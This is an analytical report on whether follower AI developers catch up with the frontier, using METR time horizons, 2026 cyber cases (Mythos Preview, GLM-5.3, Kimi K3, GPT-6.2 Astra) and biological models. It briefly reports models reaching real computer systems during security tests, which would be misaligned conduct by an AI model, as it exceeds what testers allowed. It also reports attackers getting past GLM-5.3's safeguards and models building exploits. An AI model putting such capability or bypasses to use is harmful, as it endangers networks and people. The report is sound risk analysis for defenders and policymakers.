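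In several board games, researchers have found that ratings rise roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, which makes ratings a useful measure. But once both sides play almost perfectly, extra compute may no longer win games. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that the best chess engines would keep drawing from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers give them unbalanced positions to find out which is stronger.

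The best-known unbounded measure of AI ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which this curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

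A simple argument connects the time horizon to the error rate. Suppose that a task has n steps, the model fails each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is q = (1 − ε)^n, which gives

n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

For an even chance of completing a task, the number of steps n can be about 0.69/ε, where ε is the error per step. A model that fails 1 per cent of steps can manage about 69 steps, and one that fails 0.1 per cent can manage about 693. The time horizon is therefore inversely proportional to the error per step. If that error follows reducible loss, the frontier developer's horizon in the example grows from 1.9 to 7.2 times the fixed-budget developer's.

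The formula implies that a model's 50 per cent horizon is about three times its 80 per cent horizon, but the ratio in METR's data is about five. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its limit and failed every time on another third. Many of its failures therefore came from tasks it couldn't do rather than from random slips.

Fogelson and colleagues used METR's results to compare the two measures. They started a frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier developer's horizon doubled every seven months, and the fixed-budget developer followed the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. With their constants, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at 34 percentage points in the autumn of 2026 and falls below 3 points by early 2033. Over the same period, the frontier developer's horizon grows from about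 7 times its rival's to more than 200 times. They describe these figures as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

The choice of measure also matters for safety tests. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but is more capable and does three times the damage per incident, the expected harm rises by half. The damage may have no upper limit, unlike the share of tests in which a model misbehaves.

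### Thresholds and leads

An absolute capability threshold is a bounded measure. An actor scores 0 if its model can't do the task and 1 if it can. A gap opens when the leader crosses the threshold and closes when the follower does.

With the growth rates in the MIT example, the fixed-budget developer takes 1.93 times as long as the frontier developer to reach any given amount of effective compute. If the frontier developer crosses a threshold after two years, the fixed-budget developer crosses it after 3.9. If a harder threshold takes the frontier developer ten years, it takes the fixed-budget developer 19.3. The fixed-budget developer can therefore reach every threshold eventually and still fall further behind.

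Many leads depend on quantities with no obvious ceiling, such as the length of the projects a firm can automate. Others are positional, and Fogelson and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover positional rewards, because those depend on several developers' performance at once. The frontier developer can keep winning these rewards even when the difference in scores has become tiny. But when the result of a contest is partly random, two almost equal models have almost equal chances, and the leader wins reliably only if its lead is large compared with the noise.

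Both capability thresholds and relative leads can matter for misuse. Reproducing a known software vulnerability is a fixed task, so weaker developers should eventually manage it. But more compute may keep enabling attackers to hit more targets, attack faster and adapt better to an active defender.

### What a lag in months hides

Analysts often measure how far a follower is behind the frontier in months. Months are a useful unit for thresholds, because the delay is the time other people have to prepare before the follower reaches a threshold the leader has already crossed. But they are a poor measure of the size of a lead, because the same delay covers more progress when models improve faster.

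If time horizons double every d months, the leader's horizon is 2^(m/d) times that of a follower m months behind. METR originally estimated d at about seven months. METR (2026) later found a doubling time of about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

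| Doubling time | Four months behind | Six months behind | Twelve months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5-fold gap | 1.8-fold gap | 3.3-fold gap |
| 4.3 months | 1.9-fold gap | 2.6-fold gap | 6.9-fold gap |
| 3.6 months | 2.2-fold gap | 3.2-fold gap | 10-fold gap |

If a follower had stayed six months behind throughout this acceleration, the gap in time horizon would have grown from 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold. To keep it at 1.8-fold, the follower would have had to cut its delay to about three months. The best public models in METR's November tests had horizons of up to 27 hours. At the latest rate, a developer six months behind would have a horizon of about 8.5 hours. A customer with a three-day project would notice the difference, though it might hardly matter to one whose longest job takes a working day.

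At the current pace, the average delay of four months that Epoch AI reports for open-weight models therefore corresponds to about a twofold gap in time horizon. This assumes that open models follow the same path as closed ones on METR's tasks, which may not be true of models tuned to popular benchmarks.

### How long convergence can take

The theorems describe the long run but don't give a date. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right. On the MIT loss curves, the fixed-budget model gets 1.5 per cent of these answers right after 3.3 years, and the frontier model gets 11 per cent. After ten years the figures are 36 and 87 per cent. The gap in accuracy is then close to its widest, although the gap in loss has been shrinking for more than six years. After twenty years the figures are 88 and 99.8 per cent.

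Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they converted loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The more questions a model had to answer correctly in a row, the longer the frontier developer kept its advantage. In the projection from METR's data, the gap peaks at 47 points on four-hour tasks and 34 points on one-hour tasks, and the four-hour peak comes more than a year later. Developers can also take a long time to reach a threshold that requires very high reliability. If the fixed-budget developer adds one nine of reliability every 10.9 years, it would need almost 33 years to go from 90 to 99.99 per cent.

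These calculations can't be extended very far into the future, because after twenty years of 3.57-fold growth the frontier developer would be spending more than $100 trillion on a model, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Gundlach and colleagues tested slower or no growth in spending after five years, and the gap in loss barely changed. Such a slowdown matters more on an unbounded measure, because the leader's advantage in errors or time horizon stops multiplying.

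Convergence also requires progress that followers can share. Secrecy among the leading companies would delay convergence, but Fogelson and colleagues' result holds as long as shared progress does not stop completely. If it did, a developer with a fixed budget would make no further gains and might never reach the threshold.

### What loss may miss

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their model applies to that kind of training. A language model that imitates human writing has a limited amount to learn, but one that practises on problems it generates itself may acquire skills that the writing doesn't contain.

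Even on ordinary text, models with slightly different losses can differ greatly in ability. Elementary arithmetic makes up very little of what people write, so a model that learns its rules lowers its average loss only slightly. In a contest, an opponent can make such a gap matter more by looking for situations the weaker model handles badly.

The theorem about bounded measures doesn't depend on loss, so it also covers scores on tasks that developers train with reinforcement learning. But it assumes that everyone gets the same performance from the same effective compute. If the leader has practice problems or expert feedback that nobody else can obtain, its performance follows a different curve, perhaps with a higher ceiling, and a follower may not catch up however much compute it has.

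Reinforcement learning also makes progress uneven, because it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A developer could therefore have a threefold lead in time horizon on software tasks and little or no lead in work that calls for judgement.

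The current pace may not last either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' compute. In November METR's estimate was still equivalent to tenfold growth a year. If the slowdown comes, a six-month delay will again mean a smaller gap in capability.

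### No agreed unit of capability

Saying that one model is three times as capable as another requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of ability. Temperature has one, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale. Test scores usually show only which model is better. In Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the distances between models depend partly on the curve that Epoch AI chose to link benchmark scores to ability. The numbers are also a convention, so GPT-5 could score 2.7 on the original version of the index and 150 on the current one.

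Measuring ability in hours leads to odd conclusions, even though hours look like a more natural unit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to hours, this update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis also shows that the exponential growth in time horizons corresponds to a roughly steady rise in the share of METR's tasks that models complete, with each doubling adding about 6 percentage points.

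Equal multiples are not equal gains either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow a regular pattern.

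Individual measurements are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That twelvefold range is far wider than the gap implied by a six-month delay. Long-term trends are more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. An error that shifts every horizon equally also cancels out when one model is compared with another.

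The choice of tasks may matter more than any of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmarks with figures for AI performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. If real work follows the slower trend, a given delay leaves a follower less far behind in real work than on METR's tasks.

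The MIT theorems make the choice of unit somewhat less important. Someone who thinks hours exaggerate progress can count doublings of the time horizon instead, which means taking its logarithm. In the example, the frontier developer's lead still grows, but from about one doubling to nearly three instead of from 1.9-fold to 7.2-fold. The lead would disappear only if the scale had a ceiling or rose more slowly than log log C. Whether a ceiling is appropriate depends on what the user wants from the model. A fixed threshold doesn't require a unit of general capability, because testers only have to find out whether the model can do the task.

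## What happened when a dangerous cyber capability spread?

In 2026, the ability to write a complete exploit without human help spread from one restricted model to a freely downloadable one in less than five months. Meanwhile, the leading models became able to break into networks that their predecessors could not break into a few months earlier. Government institutes and private companies tested models throughout, so there is evidence on both the threshold and the lead.

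### From a restricted model to a free download

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain this ability and make damaging attacks much easier. It withheld the model from commercial release and offered it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

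AISI already had a threshold for such a model in The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. A full attack takes 32 steps on a network of about 20 machines. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, succeeded in 3 of 10. Anthropic was therefore the only company with this ability for a few weeks at most.

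An open-weight developer reached the same threshold in July. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. AISI tested the model jointly with its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

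With only ten attempts, these counts alone cannot show that Mythos Preview was better than Kimi K3. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent, and three in ten with a rate from 7 to 65 per cent. But one success is enough to show that a model can do the task.

Kimi K3 failed a harder test in the same assessment. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and the test records how far it gets towards a working exploit. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any program. Kimi K3 produced none of these, while the leading models produced them for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. So in July, an open-weight model could sometimes take over a weakly defended network but could not write the most serious kind of browser exploit.

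Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards and gave access only to selected security partners. It released the weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

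Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so independent evidence matters. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an independent test in which Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox. No company that hosted the model, including Zhipu, blocked the work.

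In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute and took less than two days. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic test environment, and a criminal group might have to do the same. They spent a similar sum on Google Chrome and failed to break into it, but they did not rule out that a stronger open-weight model could. Early tests suggested that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, might be better at this than GLM-5.3.

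Irregular, an AI security company, also tested GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It did better than any other openly available model Irregular had tested, but worse than the leading closed models.

### How testers measured the lag

AISI measures how far a new open model lags behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports results from two kinds of test.

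The first was a set of 70 short tasks. Someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, could do the easiest. The hardest require more than ten years' experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months.

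AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, with ten attempts each and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On one network, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best even at release. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

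CAISI independently judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to Opus 4.6's, which agrees with AISI's result on the short tasks. In October, Epoch AI combined cybersecurity tests into a single score, the Cyber ECI, and used it to estimate that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The table sets these estimates beside the delays at two thresholds, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview.

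| What testers compared | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success on 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Combined cybersecurity score | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
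| At least one full completion of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | just over 3 months |
| Building complete exploits without help | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | just under 5 months |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from what each test measures. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find known flaws in real software. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had no lag on that benchmark. But Zhipu had trained the model specifically to find such flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests. Scores that combine many skills, such as Epoch AI's, also reflect these weaknesses.

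Averages also explain an apparent contradiction in the table. GLM-5.3's combined score put it six to seven months behind, which takes us back to January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. By that score, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview, although it already had the ability that had made Anthropic hold that model back. A later model can reach a particular threshold before its general ability matches that of the first model to reach it. The threshold date is more useful to someone worried about that one ability.

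AISI's July comparison matched open models with closed ones from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly. If the leading models improve sharply and then stall, a follower's lag in months can keep growing until the follower makes the same jump, then fall suddenly.

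The lag in cyber ability may also differ from the lag in general ability, but the evidence is mixed. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber and six months behind in general ability, where it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Epoch AI's figures suggest the reverse, with an average lag of four months in general ability and a lag of six to seven months in cyber. The two organisations used different tests and looked at different models, and Zhipu's special training makes GLM-5.3 an unusual case.

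None of these lags directly measures the difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model with a lead of four to seven months could complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its follower could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the projection, so the gap in ability may have been larger.

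### What it took to train and run the models

Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu attributes the whole improvement to post-training, the stage after pre-training. As part of post-training, the model practised cyber tasks in controlled environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports. Post-training also uses compute, but Zhipu did not have to train another base model. Anyone who judged the two models by their pre-training compute would have expected them to be equally dangerous.

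Running the finished models was cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Because cheaper attempts may fail more often, AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The average cost fell from $15.17 with Opus 4.6 to $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and from $12.50 with Opus 4.5 to 28 cents with V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, which may differ from the real cost of the computing. Still, at these prices, the cost of compute would stop very few criminals who already had a suitable model.

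### The frontier moved on

While open models were catching up with Mythos Preview, AISI was building harder networks. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate route for an attacker to find, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend.

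In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

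Both Astra models crossed the threshold, but the newer one's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The difference would matter little to an attacker who only wanted to get into one such network, but one with a fixed budget and many targets could afford two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

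The lack of a security team may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, up from an average of 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent. The evasion score rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. If evasion matters against a team that watches for intruders, the improvement on Zero Energy probably overstates the improvement against a well-guarded company. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets.

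By the end of the year, anyone with suitable hardware could use an ability that Anthropic had kept from the public in April. The leading models could by then defeat a network that had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, which was ahead of GLM-5.3 on most tests. But the best model may matter less to a criminal than the best one without effective safeguards, so GLM-5.3 could be more useful to them than a much stronger model that refuses to help.

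### Did defenders benefit from the head start?

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use Anthropic's lead before it disappeared. Trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Someone still has to confirm that each flaw is real and write a fix, and users have to install it. Confirming flaws can take a lot of work. In the research behind CyberGym, automated searching produced 759 crashes, from which human checkers confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to noze.

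There is good evidence that developers are fixing more software flaws than before. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. In October, the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws, though Horne expected one in the coming months.

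Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, took the lack of visible harm as evidence that people had exaggerated the danger. A few weeks before the end of October, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and more than a month later little seemed to have changed.

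There was then a rush of disclosures of serious flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert read the disclosures as a sign that defenders were finding and fixing problems, and stressed that an exploit is only one step towards doing harm. For instance, an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit a particular website.

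Lambert's evidence is more useful for judging the September release than for judging what a release in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had had access to Mythos Preview for almost five months, and software companies had fixed some of the flaws they found. A release in April would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day. The absence of a disaster in September might mean that the head start worked, that attackers are slow to adopt new tools, or that some break-ins are not yet publicly known.

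GLM-5.3 also helped defenders. Zhipu used it to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and it rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity. Some of the vulnerabilities were about 40 years old. Publishing the weights also gave the model to security teams outside Project Glasswing, though criminals got it at the same time.

### When more searching helps the defender

If attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, either could come out ahead. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied this with simple models of ground invasions and attacks on software. In each model, extra investment by both sides helped the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high.

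A simplified example shows why this can happen. Suppose that a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and repairs each one with probability d. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender has not repaired is

N × a × (1 − d)

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives the following results. In the last column, the defender searches twice as hard as the attacker and so misses a flaw with probability (1 − a)².

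| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if both search equally hard | Usable flaws if the defender searches twice as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 16 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the defender's repairs rarely remove flaws the attacker knows about. As both sides search better, the attacker then has more flaws to use. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, their finds overlap so much that further improvement leaves the attacker with fewer.

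The defender's lead also becomes more valuable as both sides improve. Searching twice as hard makes almost no difference at 5 per cent, but at 99 per cent it reduces the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Real searches are probably not independent, because AI models may tend to notice the same kinds of mistakes. This helps a defender who searches first with a stronger model, who will already have fixed many of the flaws that an attacker's weaker model would later find. This advantage is the best argument for restricted early access. But programmers keep adding code with new flaws, so a head start protects only the software that existed when defenders searched.

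The example also assumes that every repair reaches every user. If only a share s of the defender's repairs are installed on a given computer, and both sides find a share x of the flaws, the number of usable flaws becomes

N × x × (1 − s × x)

When s is 80 per cent, the number of usable flaws still falls once both sides search well enough, but 20 of the 100 remain usable even when both sides find them all. When s is below 50 per cent, every improvement that both sides share gives the attacker more usable flaws. An organisation that installs so few updates benefits only if the defender improves more than the attacker, and even then it benefits less than one that installs them all.

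Publishing a fix can put people who have not installed it at greater risk. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox started from fixes that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3 took less than two days to produce an attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send out and then sending them faster. They make no claim about whether open models will favour attackers or defenders overall.

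Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI currently suits attackers better than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let a model try things until one works, and it is usually obvious when one does. A defender has no equally clear sign of success and is working on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect. People therefore have to approve each action, which slows the defence down. Chismon concluded that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

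In the example, Chismon's point is mainly about s. Finding flaws is a technical job, and the side with the better model should be better at it. Installing the repairs depends on managers, budgets and the risk of breaking something, and a lead in AI speeds that up much less. The NCSC is trying to change this with Cyber Shield, a project that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, but it considers making such agents safe an unsolved problem.

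### A threshold that moves

As defences improve, breaking into the same target takes a better model. Mozilla, for example, repaired a flaw that Epoch AI's latest attacks had relied on, and its 27 October release should make similar attacks harder. GLM-5.3 would now have to do more to achieve the same result, even though it had not become worse at hacking.

How long a follower needs therefore depends on how fast its target improves. Suppose that a follower has a fraction F of the ability it needs, that its ability doubles every d months, and that better defences double the required ability every p months. The follower can break in after

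t = log₂(1/F) / (1/d − 1/p)

A follower might start with a quarter of the ability needed to break into a target and double its ability every 4.7 months, the doubling time AISI estimated for leading models in February. If the target never improves, the follower breaks in after 9.4 months. If defences double the required ability every year, it takes about 15 months. If they double it every 4.7 months or faster, the follower never breaks in.

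An attacker's chances against a well-maintained system depend partly on whether attackers or defenders are ahead in AI. Defenders who have better models than the attackers, or get the same models sooner, can more quickly raise the threshold of ability needed for a successful attack. Anthropic could give defenders a head start in April only because it had a lead.

A neglected system, by contrast, stays vulnerable. The outdated file-transfer program in the first section will have the same flaw next year, and a model that can exploit it now will still be able to. There seem to be many such systems. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. A lead in AI doesn't protect a system like that unless its owner fixes it.

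On 1 December, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned these owners in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advised technical teams to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. A Lawfare column went further, arguing that governments should prepare for everyone to have such a model on their desk and should do more to strengthen their own systems and those of private companies.

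OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in July still holds, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities will appear between about March and June 2027. Organisations with networks like Zero Energy have roughly until then to make them harder to break into.

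## Is compute a barrier to dangerous biological capability?

A browser company can send its users a fix within a week. Countering a new disease takes much longer, because people have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug. A defender with a better model might find a treatment sooner, but the later steps could still take months. Leading developers therefore can't count on their stronger models to protect people from misuse of weaker ones.

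This makes biology the clearest case of a threshold. A group that produced and released a dangerous pathogen could kill many people whether its model was the best in the world or the hundredth best. Every additional group with this ability adds to the danger, whereas an additional trading firm mostly takes profits from existing firms. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should respond early to capabilities that favour attackers this strongly, and prepare ways to restrict their spread. AI developers and government testing institutes already treat an AI-assisted biological attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

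An attacker might use a specialised biological model, which learns from DNA or protein sequences and predicts, for example, a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation. These models mainly help people who already know what to look for. A general language model can explain, plan and troubleshoot in ordinary language, so it might guide someone with no training. Specialised models usually take far less compute to train than general language models.

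### Specialised biological models

Pilz and colleagues estimate that an early version of AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, three orders of magnitude less than GPT-3, which appeared in the same year. Some later biological models used much more compute. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model, at six times the 10^23 FLOP at which President Biden's order required developers to report such models.

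Evo 2, a model that predicts and generates DNA sequences, is larger still. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe one version with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, and another with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The figures for Evo 2 below use a common rule of thumb that estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

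| Model | Trained on | Approximate training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, early version | Proteins | 10^20 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | Text | 3 × 10^23 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 |
| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Largest training runs of 2025 | Mostly text | more than 10^26 |

Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that Evo 2 took about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold. That would put AlphaFold at about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the comparison is probably with a later version.

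Even the larger Evo 2 used about 2 per cent as much compute as the largest training runs. Its developers trained it on 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed, the training would have taken about a month. Renting the chips at $2 each per hour would have cost about $3 million. Most individuals could not afford this, but a government, a company or a well-funded university could.

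Most users don't have to train a model themselves, because Evo 2's developers published its weights, code and training data. According to *Evo 2*, Arc Institute's review of the first year of the model it helped build, users downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from one site alone. Running a finished model of this size takes a few chips at most.

Training data can limit a biological model more than compute does. Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants and animals, from Evo 2's training data. Evo 2 modelled those viruses poorly, and its predictions about mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. Training with 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP did not make up for the missing data. A smaller model trained on the right data could therefore be more dangerous than Evo 2. *The time window before biological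 AI spreads* (2026) adds that outsiders can't easily judge models trained on private or state-controlled data.

Leaving out data may not be a lasting safeguard. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that language models could help users remove safeguards from open-weight biological models. Some developers instead offer their models only through a website or an API. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that this may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the models can do.

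### When language models reached the level of concern

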